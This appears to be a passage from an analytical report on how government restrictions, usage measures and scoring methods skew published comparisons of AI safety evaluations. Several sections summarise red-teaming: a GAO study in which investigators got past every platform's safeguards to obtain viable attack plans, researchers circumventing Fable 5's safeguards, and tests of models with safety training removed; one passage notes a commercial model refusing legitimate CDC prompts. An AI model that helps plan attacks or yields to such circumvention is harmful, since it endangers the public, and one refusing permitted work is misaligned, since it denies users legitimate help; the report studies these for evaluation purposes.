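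Courts have since reached opposite conclusions about the designation, because Hegseth relied on two laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March and ruled against most of them on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for publicly criticizing it. She also noted that the government had conceded Claude is no riskier to national security than any other "black box" AI model.

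The other case, in the federal appeals court for the District of Columbia, concerned the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. The court refused on 8 April to suspend the designation and upheld it by two votes to one on 25 September. According to Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, the majority wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design".

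The appeals judges disagreed about whether a supply-chain risk has to involve bad intent. The act refers to people who sabotage a system, maliciously add unwanted functions or "otherwise manipulate" it. The majority decided that "manipulate" does not have to imply a hostile motive, so a company that openly limits what its product will do can qualify. In dissent, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson argued that Congress meant deceptive acts of subversion. This account comes from *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) by CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in the case. On the majority's reading, the label describes a company's willingness to restrict its product, not the result of a safety test.

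On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and it was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear it.

For now, the Pentagon can remove Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it in defense work. University researchers without defense contracts can still test Claude. A laboratory with some defense funding probably can too if it keeps the projects separate, but it may decide this isn't worth the risk. After the September ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome advised contractors to consider whether to drop Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*.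 The clearest loss is in comparisons that contractors run for the Pentagon, since these are the most likely to guide military buyers.

The government feared that Anthropic could secretly change how Claude behaves, perhaps during a war. But Anthropic can't reach or alter a model once the department has installed it, and the department and its cloud providers test each new version before using it. Testing might still miss behavior that only an unusual request triggers, so the fear has some basis. It applies equally to other companies' closed models, though, and excluding Claude from tests does nothing to resolve it.

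### Eighteen days without Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The export controls of June 2026 affected far more evaluators, but for a much shorter time. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 use the same underlying model. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards, and provided Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. The dates below come from Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

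| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models |
| 12 June | The government bars foreign nationals, and Anthropic withdraws both models from all users |
| 26 June | The government approves Mythos 5 for a set of US organizations |
| 30 June | The controls end |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |

The directive covered every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including those who worked for Anthropic, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Because the directive took effect immediately and Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, the company shut out Americans too. Other Claude models stayed online.

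The government never published its export-control directive to Anthropic. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* identifies the Export Controls Reform Act of 2018 as the most likely legal basis. Under that act, the Commerce Department can privately tell a company that it needs a license for a particular export, and it has often done this with computer chips bound for China. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the directive the first known US use of export controls on a particular frontier model. Without published criteria, evaluators can't predict which model might become unavailable next.

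Officials acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. Fable 5's absence from comparisons is therefore informative missingness, because the model became unavailable after a reported safety failure and as a result of it. A comparison run in late June could have included OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which had no such restriction, but not Fable 5, whose safeguards were in dispute.

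The government had an understandable reason to act quickly. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, quoted a security researcher who thought the company had invited the order by talking about its product as if it were a weapon. If the safeguards on such a model might be failing, it is reasonable to pause access while someone checks them.

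The pause also stopped most outsiders from checking Anthropic's claim that weaker models could produce the same results as those in the Amazon report. Independent researchers could test GPT-5.5 or the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, but they couldn't run Fable 5 for comparison until the dispute was over. The directive also applied to allied governments. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before launch, but its British staff were foreign nationals under the directive.

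Fable 5 came back with a new classifier, an automated filter that checks requests, which Anthropic had trained to block the reported technique. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding. A team that tested Fable 5 between 9 and 12 June therefore has results for a version that users can no longer reach, and its figures for harmful answers and unnecessary refusals could both be out of date.

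Some programs that use Claude through an API switch to another model when the requested one is unavailable, so a research team running automated tests without checking its settings could have recorded Opus 4.8's answers as Fable 5's. Greenberg Traurig advised companies to check their model names and fallback settings, including in testing environments.

After the controls ended, Mythos 5 returned only to selected US-based organizations that the government had approved, according to Newsday. Most outside researchers could therefore test the underlying model only through Fable 5, with its safeguards in place.

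Chinese evaluators are in a weaker position than American ones. While the directive on Fable 5 was in force, nobody had access to the model, so it affected both groups about equally. But the approvals for Mythos 5 left out Chinese laboratories, and they can't download closed American models as a substitute. American researchers who lose access to DeepSeek's app can usually still run its weights. Chinese researchers can do the same with OpenAI's open-weight models, but those are a poor guide to GPT-5 or Claude. Chinese comparisons are therefore more likely to omit the leading American systems altogether, while comparisons from Texas or Buffalo are more likely to include a Chinese model in a form few people use.

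### Classified tests

Governments also test models in ways that the public can't see. In October 2024, a memorandum from President Joe Biden called on the Energy Department and other agencies to run AI safety tests in classified settings, Axios reported. Such tests cover the model, but the results are missing from public comparisons.

The case for secrecy is strongest with nuclear weapons. A thorough test of whether a model reveals weapons secrets has to draw on those secrets, so publishing the questions and correct answers could cause the harm the test is meant to prevent. Secret questions are also unlikely to end up in a model's training data. A model that has already seen the questions can score well without being any safer.

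Anthropic and the NNSA have been able to publish some of their work. Together with national laboratories, they built a classifier that separates worrying conversations about nuclear technology from harmless ones. Anthropic reported 96% accuracy in preliminary tests. In a more detailed account, it reported that the classifier passed all the harmless conversations in a synthetic test set and caught almost 95% of the worrying ones. The company also offered to share the approach with other AI developers. But these figures measure how well a filter works, not what Claude itself would reveal, and readers can't use them to judge whether Claude is safer than GPT or Gemini.

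Since March 2025 the Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a set of models for national-security customers. The monitoring system for these models records risk scores but can't intervene, and their usage policy permits some work that the commercial policy forbids, such as offensive cyber operations. Before approving a new version, officials and cloud providers test its answers to realistic prompts and compare them with answers from other models and from people. Outside researchers can't repeat these tests because the models aren't on public sale.

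The commercial Claude is a poor substitute for Claude Gov in testing. In 2025 the commercial model refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic had to work with its partners to fix the problem. If a public study found frequent refusals in the commercial model, that would be little evidence of what military users see, and a low rate of harmful answers would not show that Claude Gov is equally cautious.

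Early government access may widen the gap between what officials know and what the public knows. Anthropic worked with the government on the approach behind the executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. After the dispute over Fable 5, the company promised selected agencies expanded early access to any model that significantly advances abilities relevant to national security. Those agencies can test the model and its safeguards before public release, which should help officials find serious problems sooner. What others learn from the tests depends on what the agencies publish.

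When test evidence stays private, the public often learns only the conclusion. In its statement of 12 June, Anthropic said that government and private testers had spent thousands of hours testing Fable 5's safeguards and had shown them to be substantially more effective than those of any earlier model. That may well be true, but the statement doesn't list the earlier models or give their scores, so readers can't tell how close the next best one came. They also can't calculate worst-case bounds, because they don't know how many models the testers compared.

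### The reasons researchers give

Researchers may not mention a restriction that affected their choice of models. Srikantha and colleagues, Al Hasan and Biswas, and Ulurmak and Kurban all explained why they left out certain models, and none of the three papers gave a government restriction as the reason. Three papers are too few to show how often researchers cite one.

Bans can also affect a study before anyone starts writing the paper. A researcher at UT Austin who knows that the university blocks DeepSeek's app may plan a study without DeepSeek and never think of that as an omission. A laboratory that stopped buying Claude in March may describe the models it tested as the ones it had available. Both papers would accurately list the models tested, but readers couldn't tell that a government rule had shaped the list.

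## How much real use the tested models represent

A list of tested models gives each model one line, whether a billion people use it or a few thousand, so readers also need usage figures to judge how much a missing model matters. Companies and analysts measure use in several ways, and their figures differ so widely that the same study can seem to cover most of the market or less than half of it.

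### Ways of counting use

The easiest figure to find is the number of visits to chatbot websites. Similarweb's *AI Search Stats 2026* puts visits to generative AI platforms at an average of 9.5 billion a month in the year to May 2026. A visit starts when someone loads a page and ends after 30 minutes without activity, or at midnight, according to Graphite's *AI Is Much Bigger Than You Think*.

Counts of website visits leave out apps, where most of the activity is. Graphite, a marketing agency that works with Similarweb's data, estimated that mobile apps accounted for 83% of the use of five leading chatbots. EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026) reports that Graphite counted 76 billion web and app sessions across just six chatbots in September 2026. That is eight times Similarweb's monthly average for websites.

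Graphite had no app records against which to check the app figures. It did compare Similarweb's web estimates with the traffic records of eight websites, and the two mostly rose and fell together. The definitions may also inflate app use. Someone who opens an app six times in an hour could add six sessions, while opening a website as often would add one visit. Graphite acknowledges that its chief executive, who wrote the study, has a financial interest in arguing that AI is large and growing.

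Counts of active users measure how many people use a model, not how much they use it. ChatGPT had more than 1.1 billion monthly users in the spring of 2026, Gemini 662 million and Claude 245 million, according to Tech Newsday's *ChatGPT falls below 50% market share, Gemini and Claude gain ground* (2026). OpenAI counts weekly users, and OODA Loop noted in June that OpenAI's latest figure was 900 million, from February. Both ChatGPT figures can be right, since someone who asks it one question a month counts as a monthly user but isn't a weekly user in most weeks.

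User counts also don't show how heavily people use each product. Epoch AI, a research group, found that in November 2025 ChatGPT's users spent 17 minutes a day in the app and Gemini's about 11. The counts can also include the same person more than once. A measure from Sensor Tower, a market research firm, counts someone who uses both a brand's app and its website only once, but it still counts someone who uses both ChatGPT and Gemini once for each.

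Downloads are a poor guide to use. Epoch AI reports that people downloaded the ChatGPT app 1.9 billion times in the year to September 2025, but OpenAI announced in October that ChatGPT had just over 800 million weekly users. The other downloads include those by people who replaced a phone, added a second device or lost interest. Downloads are an even poorer guide for open-weight models, because one company may download a model once and serve it to thousands of customers, while an automated system may download the same file every night without anyone using the model.

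Counting tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, comes closest to measuring how much work a model does, and the count can include use through an API. Epoch AI points out that people can use more tokens without starting more sessions, because reasoning models tend to write longer answers. But token counts give great weight to long jobs. A programmer's coding agent can process more text in an afternoon than a teenager's chats do in months, so token counts would be of little use in a study of teenagers' safety.

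Much of the use these counts miss takes place inside other products. Rijo (2026), in *Claude gains 540% in visits with 0.46% from paid traffic, Similarweb finds*, describes rapid growth in visits to Claude's website but leaves open how Anthropic's API business, which brings in about 45% of the company's revenue, is changing. People who use Claude through another company's software may not know it, and that use adds no visits to Claude's website. Similarly, Graphite left out Grok's web traffic from before January 2025 because the chatbot was then a page within X, and Graphite couldn't measure its traffic separately.

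### How far the 2026 figures disagree

ChatGPT has the largest share on every measure, but that share ranges from under half to more than four-fifths. The table takes Sensor Tower's figures from Nolan (2026) and Similarweb's from the marketing agency Salience. It also includes two of Graphite's own estimates.

| What the count covers | Period | ChatGPT's share |
|---|---|---|
| Users of AI assistants (Sensor Tower) | End of May 2026 | 46.4% |
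| Visits to generative AI websites (Similarweb) | About May 2026 | About 52% |
| Web and app sessions, six chatbots (Graphite) | September 2026 | Over 81% |
| Web and app sessions, five chatbots (Graphite) | October to December 2025 | 89% |

The lowest figure is a share of people and the highest two are shares of activity. Sensor Tower gives Gemini 27.7% and Claude 10.3%. Dividing each assistant's monthly users by its share gives a total of about 2.4 billion for all three, so the shares evidently come from user counts. ChatGPT had 61.35 billion sessions in September, or about 56 for each of its 1.1 billion users. The other five chatbots had fewer than 15 billion sessions combined. Even if all of those belonged to Gemini and Claude, their users would average only 16 sessions each. The comparison is rough because the figures come from different firms and months, but it suggests that people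 open ChatGPT far more often than its rivals.

Estimates for smaller products can differ even more in proportion. The analytics firm Apptopia estimated Grok's share of the app market at 15.2%, Fortune (2026) reported in February. Sensor Tower put both Grok and Meta AI below 5%, according to OODA Loop. Leaving Grok out of CCDH's *Killer Apps* would exclude about a seventh of use by Apptopia's estimate, but less than a twentieth by Sensor Tower's.

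Meta AI's share is surprisingly low for an assistant built into WhatsApp, Instagram and Facebook. A likely explanation is that the figure mainly reflects Meta AI's own app and website. A firm that measures apps from outside can't tell people who use Meta AI in a WhatsApp chat from other WhatsApp users. The same problem affects measurements of Microsoft's Copilot and the AI answers in Google's search results.

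The usage data also have gaps. Graphite counts only ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Grok, Perplexity and DeepSeek. DeepSeek is the only Chinese service among them, and the data leave out ByteDance's Doubao, Alibaba's Qwen, Copilot and Meta AI. ChatGPT's 81% is therefore its share of use across these six chatbots, not of AI use worldwide. If the missing services were counted and together had 20 billion sessions a month, ChatGPT's share would be about 64%. If they had as many sessions as the six combined, it would be about 40%. A study that leaves out Doubao could look nearly complete by Graphite's count but miss a large part of what people in China use.

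Global usage figures may not reflect which models the people in a study use, either. In *Examining Artificial Intelligence Chatbots' Responses in Providing Human Papillomavirus Vaccine Information*, Laily, Schwab-Reese and colleagues (2026) tested how chatbots answer young adults' questions about the HPV vaccine. They chose ChatGPT mainly because it had the most traffic, and reasoned that many young adults were therefore likely to use it. That is a sensible guess, but a survey of young adults would be better evidence.

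Their panel also shows why choosing popular products doesn't make the results representative. ChatGPT had 100 to 150 million visits a day, DeepSeek fewer than 50 million and Claude fewer than 15 million. Docus, included because it specializes in health, had no traffic figure. Each chatbot supplied two of the study's eight conversations. This equal split does little harm because Laily and colleagues mostly describe the chatbots separately, but an average across the eight conversations would have given Claude as much weight as ChatGPT, which had at least six times its traffic.

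### The GAO's study of the four most used platforms

In November 2026 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, released *Artificial Intelligence*, a study that chose platforms by how widely they were used. It names ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok as the four most used generative AI platforms as of April 2026, based on usage statistics. This is a proper inclusion rule because it includes both a measure and a date. Different statistics could have put another product, such as Meta AI, in fourth place.

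The GAO's panel had good coverage by both main counts. Three of its chatbots, ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, had 84% of users in Sensor Tower's figures. The panel left out only two of the six chatbots in Graphite's count, Perplexity and DeepSeek.

Investigators randomly assigned each platform to an attack scenario involving either mass casualties or economic harm. All four produced plans that the GAO judged viable, each in under 12 hours. Every platform's safeguards reacted at some point, for instance by refusing a request or suspending an account, but the investigators got past them. The GAO says that the information wasn't new, but that the platforms turned it into a plan within hours instead of weeks or months.

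This is strong evidence that a failure exists, and it matters more because the tested products are well known. Senator Maggie Hassan, who requested the study, plans to hold hearings on AI risks in January (Mascaro, 2026, *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks*).

But buyers can't use the study to choose among the four models, because it doesn't show which results belong to which model. The GAO published the results under the letters A to D, which it also assigned at random, and withheld details of the models to prevent misuse.

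Even if the platforms were named, most comparisons between them would be unfair, because only two of the six possible pairs faced the same scenario. All four platforms failed, so their main results are also identical.

ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) reported that the investigators ran the experiment only once on each platform. One run is very weak evidence of how often a platform fails. A platform that fails in one such attempt in 20 and a platform that fails every time could both have produced this result, and the difference would matter a great deal to a buyer.

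The age of the results is another problem. Mascaro reports that Google told the GAO the tests had used earlier models. Anthropic accepted that a determined tester can get harmful material out of an AI system, but said it could not verify the findings. The GAO shared its findings with the companies on request, so they may be able to learn more from the study than their customers can.

### Bounds on a use-weighted rate

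When a study reports how often each product fails, readers can combine those rates with usage figures to calculate a use-weighted failure rate, an average in which each product counts in proportion to its use. This rate is each product's share of all use multiplied by its failure rate, added up over every product.

The untested products have a known share of use but no measured failure rate. If the tested products account for 60% of use and fail 10% of the time, they contribute 0.6 × 10%, or 6 percentage points, to the overall failure rate. The untested products account for the other 40% of use, so the worst-case bounds on the overall rate are 6%, if they never fail, and 46%, if they always fail.

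The gap between the bounds always equals the untested share of use, here 40 points. Running more tests on the same products would make the 10% figure more precise but would not narrow the gap. Testing another large product would. The table adds one with 25% of use, which raises coverage to 85%.

| How often the added product fails | Lowest overall rate | Highest overall rate |
|---|---|---|
| Not tested | 6% | 46% |
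| 4% | 7% | 22% |
| 20% | 11% | 26% |
| 60% | 21% | 36% |

The range for the overall rate shrinks from 40 points to 15 whatever the new product's failure rate, which affects only where the range lies. A product with 1% of use would narrow the range by one point, so researchers would have to test 25 such products to narrow it as much.

The 10% in this example must be weighted by use. A tested group might consist of one product with 50% of all use that fails 5% of the time, and another with 10% of all use that fails 15% of the time. Their simple average is 10%, but they contribute only 4 percentage points to the overall failure rate. The true range would then be 4% to 44%, and a reader who relied on the published average would set both ends too high.

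The range of possible overall failure rates also depends on how the analyst counts use. Suppose a study tests only ChatGPT and finds that it fails 10% of the time. Using Sensor Tower's estimate of ChatGPT's share of users, the overall failure rate is between about 5% and 58%. Using Graphite's estimate of its share of sessions, the rate is between about 8% and 27%. An evaluator who publishes a use-weighted rate should name the usage measure and preferably show the result with a second one.

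The original range of 6% to 46% allows for untested products that never fail or always fail. The upper extreme is not absurd, since Perplexity assisted every time in CCDH's scenarios. Analysts who find the range too cautious can narrow it by assuming more about the untested products. If those products fail between 5% and 50% of the time, the range becomes 8% to 26%. This narrower range is only as reliable as the evidence for the 5% and 50% limits, which the original range does not need.

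### The Tech Against Terrorism pilot

The organization Tech Against Terrorism tested a very different set of models from the GAO's. In the July 2026 pilot of its Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark, it graded nearly 2,500 responses from 23 open-weight models and four closed ones. Around a third of the responses helped with harmful requests more than an ordinary search would have. The testers asked each question once and did not argue with refusals, so the pilot probably understates what a persistent user could obtain.

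The tested models reflect the range of models that exist better than they reflect what people use. If each model gave the same number of answers, the four closed models supplied only 15% of the total. In Graphite's count, ChatGPT had more than 80% of sessions across six chatbots. The pilot's "third" is therefore not a reliable estimate of how often such requests would succeed on the services most people use. The true figure could be lower or higher, because the pilot found no simple divide between open and closed models. The models ranked safest were Claude, which is closed, and Falcon3, an open-weight model from Abu Dhabi.

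Two of the 27 models were copies of open-weight models from which other people had removed the safety training. They complied with 89% and 100% of requests, and may account for much of the headline figure.

Working this out requires assuming that "around a third" means 33.3%, that every model gave the same number of answers, and that every compliant answer from the two models gave real help. The third assumption is needed because the headline figure measures real help, while the 89% and 100% measure compliance, and a model can comply with a request and still give a useless answer. Under these assumptions, the rate for the other 25 models would be (27 × 33.3 − 89 − 100) ÷ 25, or about 28%. The table shows how the result changes when the second or third assumption changes.

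| Answers from the two altered models | Share of their compliant answers that gave real help | Rate for all 27 | Rate without the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| As many each as the other models | All | 33% | 28% |
| As many each as the other models | Half | 33% | 32% |
| Twice as many each as the other models | All | 33% | 24% |

The two models probably raised the headline figure by between one and five points. They could have raised it by more only if they supplied an unusually large share of the answers. In the first row, they make up 7% of the panel and give 21% of the helpful answers, but more than a quarter of the other models' answers still gave real help.

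The pilot's refusal rate, 57% of requests fully refused, allows a similar check with fewer assumptions. The two altered models could have fully refused at most 11% and 0% of requests respectively, because a compliant answer isn't a full refusal. If all the models gave equal numbers of answers, leaving those two out would raise the refusal rate to 61% or 62%. The main finding holds up well on both measures, but if the assumptions in the first row are right, "about 28%" would more fairly describe models as their developers released them.

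### Dangerous models that few people use

Weighting by use would almost eliminate the two altered models' effect on the overall failure rate. If such models carried 0.1% of all AI use and complied with 95% of harmful requests, they would add less than a tenth of a percentage point to the weighted rate. Tech Against Terrorism would see that as a reason to distrust the weighting, and it has a good argument. People planning attacks don't choose chatbots in proportion to their popularity. Someone running a private copy of an altered model has no account that a company could suspend, and no developer can withdraw the copy.

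For a question about terrorism, the right weights would reflect which models people use when they seek that kind of help. If a fifth of those people used altered models, those models would add 19 percentage points to the failure rate for such requests, even though almost nobody else used them. The one-fifth is invented for the example, and nobody has a reliable figure. Depending on the real share, altered models could add a tenth of a point or 19 points.

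There is little evidence from real cases. Tech Against Terrorism has recorded more than 30 plots or attacks in which AI served as an assistant, involving at least 11 tools. ABC News reports that, according to authorities, gunmen in Florida and Canada used AI to plan mass shootings. Recorded cases probably undercount models run privately, because investigators can request records from a hosted service, while a copy on someone's own computer may leave no trace outside it. So even if most known attackers used popular chatbots, that would not prove that altered models are rarely involved.

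There are also reasons to keep testing popular services first. Many people who drift towards violence probably use whichever service is already on their phone, and the GAO's results suggest that a determined person may not need another one. Removing a model's safety training can make it less capable, and many altered models are small, so a model that answers every request may not be much help.

Evaluators should test rare but dangerous models, but compliance is the least useful thing to measure in them. People altered these models to make them comply, so researchers learn little from a result near 100%. It is more useful to test whether the answers are accurate enough to be dangerous, and how well a popular open-weight model's safety training withstands attempts to remove it. Tech Against Terrorism wants developers to run the second test before they publish a model's weights.

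Results for altered models should appear in separate rows and be left out of any average meant to describe ordinary use. The pilot's design suits this because it tested both altered models alongside their standard versions. The difference within each pair shows how much protection the model lost when its safety training was removed, and it doesn't depend on how many people use either version.

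## How adding or removing a model changes a ranking

The two altered models in the Tech Against Terrorism pilot shifted its averages but did not change any other model's result. But when a method scores models against one another, adding or removing one can cause a rank reversal between two others whose answers haven't changed.

### Scores that stand alone and scores that depend on the panel

A pass rate stands alone, as the scores in *Killer Apps* do, and so does an average of pass rates over several tests.

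If one test rates toxicity from 0 to 1 and another counts successful attacks out of 500, the attack count would largely determine a plain average of the two. When tests use different scales, evaluators therefore often convert each result into a relative score before averaging. In the table, s is a model's result on one test and n is the number of models in the panel.

| Method | Score on one test | What it takes from the other models |
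|---|---|---|
| Pass rate | s | Nothing |
| Win rate | rivals beaten ÷ (n − 1) | Every rival's position |
| Rescaling between best and worst | (s − worst) ÷ (best − worst) | The highest and lowest results |
| Distance from the average | (s − average) ÷ standard deviation | The average and the spread |

Mean win rate is a model's win rate averaged over all the tests. Some researchers divide by the number of models, n, instead of n − 1, which changes the figures but not the ranking.

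### A worked reversal

Suppose four models take three tests. Two measure how often a model refuses harmful requests, and the third measures how often it answers harmless ones.

| Model | Weapons requests refused | Self-harm requests refused | Harmless requests answered | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 90% | 60% | 80.0% |
| B | 80% | 80% | 75% | 78.3% |
| C | 60% | 60% | 70% | 63.3% |
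| D | 50% | 50% | 65% | 55.0% |

If evaluators test only models A and B, A wins two of the three tests, so its mean win rate is 0.67 and B's is 0.33. When they add C and D, A beats all three other models on each of the first two tests and none on the third, so its mean win rate stays at (1 + 1 + 0) ÷ 3 = 0.67. B beats two of the three other models on each of the first two tests and all three on the last, so its mean win rate rises to (2/3 + 2/3 + 1) ÷ 3 = 0.78, which puts it above A.

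The reversal happens because win rates measure the distance between two models by how many other models score between them. On the harmful requests, no other model scores between A and B, so each of A's wins puts it one place ahead of B. On the harmless requests, C and D both score between them, so A's single loss puts it three places behind B.

The other two relative scores reverse the order as well.

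| Method | A (two models) | B (two models) | A (four models) | B (four models) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average pass rate | 80.0% | 78.3% | 80.0% | 78.3% |
| Mean win rate | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| Rescaling between best and worst | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| Distance from the average | 0.33 | −0.33 | 0.40 | 0.87 |

In the last method, dividing by the spread of results causes the reversal. Adding C and D roughly triples the spread on the harmful requests, so A's ten-point lead there counts for less. It also narrows the spread on the harmless requests, so differences there count for more. Subtracting the average doesn't affect the order, because it takes the same amount off both models.

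C and D could easily be smaller or older versions of B. If B's developer entered one near-copy that always did slightly worse than B, the mean win rates of A and B would both be 0.67. With two such copies, B's would rise to 0.78, and with nine, to 0.93. This can happen without the developer intending it, because many companies sell the same model in several sizes and a thorough evaluator might test them all.

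A single extreme model can change the ranking when scores are rescaled. Adding an altered model that obeys every request, and so scores 0%, 0% and 100%, would leave A at 0.67 but raise B to 0.72. A model that almost nobody uses would then change which of two popular models ranks first. Mean win rate handles this case better, keeping A first with 0.67 to B's 0.50.

### What Arrow's theorem does and doesn't rule out

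The economist Kenneth Arrow studied the same problem in elections around 1950. His condition of independence of irrelevant alternatives requires that the order of two candidates depend only on how each voter ranks those two. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, applied his theorem to AI by treating tests as voters and models as candidates. They proved that no method that uses only each test's ranking can meet all four of these conditions:

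- No single test dictates the overall order.
- A model that beats another on every test ranks above it overall.
- The order of two models doesn't depend on which other models are in the panel.
- The method produces a ranking for every possible pattern of results, with at least three tests and three models.

Mean win rate meets all of them except the third. In Zhang and Hardt's own example, two models tie over nine tests, and a newcomer that changes nothing about their order on any test puts one ahead by 19 wins to 16. (The paper prints 17, a slip that doesn't affect the order.)

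The theorem shows that some pattern of results will cause trouble, but not that most patterns do. It also doesn't cover methods that use the size of each result, such as averaging pass rates. Those methods require someone to decide whether ten points on one test are worth ten points on another.

Evaluators can also give up a different condition by using pairwise majority, which ranks one model above another if it does better on most of the tests. A beats B on two of the three tests above, and adding another model can't change that. But majorities can form a cycle, as Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* If three tests rank three models ABC, BCA and CAB, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two tests to one, so pairwise majority doesn't produce a ranking.

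Majority rule produces circles only when the tests disagree in a particular way. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) characterizes when a benchmark can satisfy Arrow's other conditions if it doesn't have to handle every possible pattern of disagreement. A classic case from voting theory fits safety testing quite well. In it, the models can be placed on a line from most to least cautious, and each model's score on a test falls the further it is from the point that scores highest on that test. With an odd number of such tests and no ties, majority rule never produces a circle. Models A to D follow this pattern, and majority rule ranks them in alphabetical order.

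### Diverse tests make rankings less stable

Zhang and Hardt measured how large the problem is in real benchmarks, which Arrow's theorem doesn't show. They compared two properties, diversity and sensitivity. Diversity is how much the tests disagree about the order of the models, from 0 for complete agreement to 1 for no agreement. Sensitivity is how much the overall ranking moves after a change that shouldn't matter.

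For 11 benchmarks that rank models by win rate, the study took the top fifth of the models and searched the rest for the additions that would most change the order at the top. Adding models can't change the other models' average scores, so for seven benchmarks that use averages, the study put random errors into the answer keys instead. These errors shrink the gaps between models on a test without changing which model is better at it.

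More diverse benchmarks were more sensitive. Among benchmarks that use averages, the correlation between diversity and the share of model pairs that swapped places was 0.96. OpenLLM, which mixes common-sense, mathematics and science tests, had a diversity of 0.82. The worst set of errors swapped 54% of its pairs of models and moved one model 86% of the way along the ranking. SuperGLUE, whose tests resemble one another, had a diversity of 0.13. Its worst set of errors swapped 12% of pairs and moved one model 33% of the way along the ranking.

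The link was weaker among the win-rate benchmarks, with a correlation of 0.61, perhaps because Zhang and Hardt had to fill in missing results to measure diversity. In more than half of these benchmarks, adding models could push a leading model down by at least half the length of the ranking.

That can sound worse than it is. The group whose ranking changed most came from a benchmark of 26 image generators. Its top fifth was about five models, so half the length of that group's ranking was two places. In HELM, Stanford University's benchmark of language models, the top fifth on accuracy was 13 models, so the same fraction would be six places. These are also worst cases, because the researchers searched for the most disruptive additions, and ordinary releases would usually change a ranking less.

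There is good reason for safety benchmarks to include diverse tests. Deniz and colleagues found that GPT-5 and GPT-4o changed places between jailbreaks and privacy, and a benchmark without one of those tests would be more stable but less informative. Evaluators who want a broad picture should expect the overall ranking to change easily and should publish the results of each test separately.

### HELM's move away from win rates

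HELM's designers adopted mean win rate while trying to close coverage gaps. Before HELM, developers had tested the average model on only 17.9% of the benchmark's 16 core scenarios, or about three, according to *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022). Some prominent models had no scenarios in common. If developers had picked three scenarios at random for each model, about half of all pairs of models would have shared none. The HELM team ran 30 models under the same conditions and raised average coverage to 96.0%.

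After filling in its table of results, the HELM team needed to combine tests with different scales into one ranking. It used mean win rate, which *Efficient Benchmarking of Language Models* (2023) describes as a version of the Borda count, an election method that gives candidates points for their place on each ballot. So although HELM had nearly complete results for its own panel, the order of any two models could still depend on which 28 others the team had chosen.

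In 2025 the HELM team used mean scores instead of win rates for a new leaderboard, HELM Capabilities. Gordienko and colleagues explain that win rates depend on the set of models and that tiny differences in results affect them too much. Later leaderboards from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models also use mean scores, including *HELM Arabic* (2025), which has a safety test among its seven benchmarks. HELM Arabic leaves out models whose "thinking" mode users can't turn off. This is a coverage gap, but because the leaderboard uses mean scores, the gap can't change the order of the remaining models.

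A leaderboard that Stanford CRFM published in September 2025 shows how the choice of scoring method can change a ranking. Its five tests measure how well 11 models handle long documents, not how safe they are, but the same arithmetic applies to safety scores. GPT-4.1 mini has the second-highest mean score and Llama 4 Maverick the fifth-highest. Ranking the models by mean win rate instead, with a tie counted as half a win, swaps the two.

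The same results contain a real rank reversal. Palmyra X5, from the company Writer, leads GPT-4.1 mini in mean win rate, 0.67 to 0.65.

| Models in the panel | GPT-4.1 mini | Palmyra X5 |
|---|---|---|
| All 11 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| Without Meta's two Llama models | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| These two only | 0.60 | 0.40 |

Leaving out Meta's models moves OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini ahead of a Writer model in the ranking. By mean score, GPT-4.1 mini leads the Writer model 0.530 to 0.525, whichever other models are included.

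Mean scores, though, give less weight to tests on which models score similarly. The best and worst models are only 0.066 apart on the summarization test, so it can shift a model's mean by at most 0.013, compared with 0.07 for one of the question-answering tests. Llama 4 Scout came first in summarization but eighth overall. Win rates would have given summarization as much weight as any other test, which was the reason for using them.

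HELM went into maintenance mode on 1 June 2026, and its volunteer maintainers will add no new evaluations to the leaderboards, according to its *Maintenance Mode Policy*. New models can therefore no longer change the order of the old ones there, but the leaderboards will omit more and more of the models people use.

### Ratings from head-to-head votes

LMArena's public leaderboard, Chatbot Arena, ranks models by visitors' votes instead of fixed tests. A visitor types a request, sees answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The votes measure preference rather than safety, but a safety evaluator could use the same method by asking judges which of two answers is less harmful.

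Arena turns the votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952. It gives each AI model a strength θ and assumes that model i beats model j with this probability:

P(i beats j) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θi − θj))

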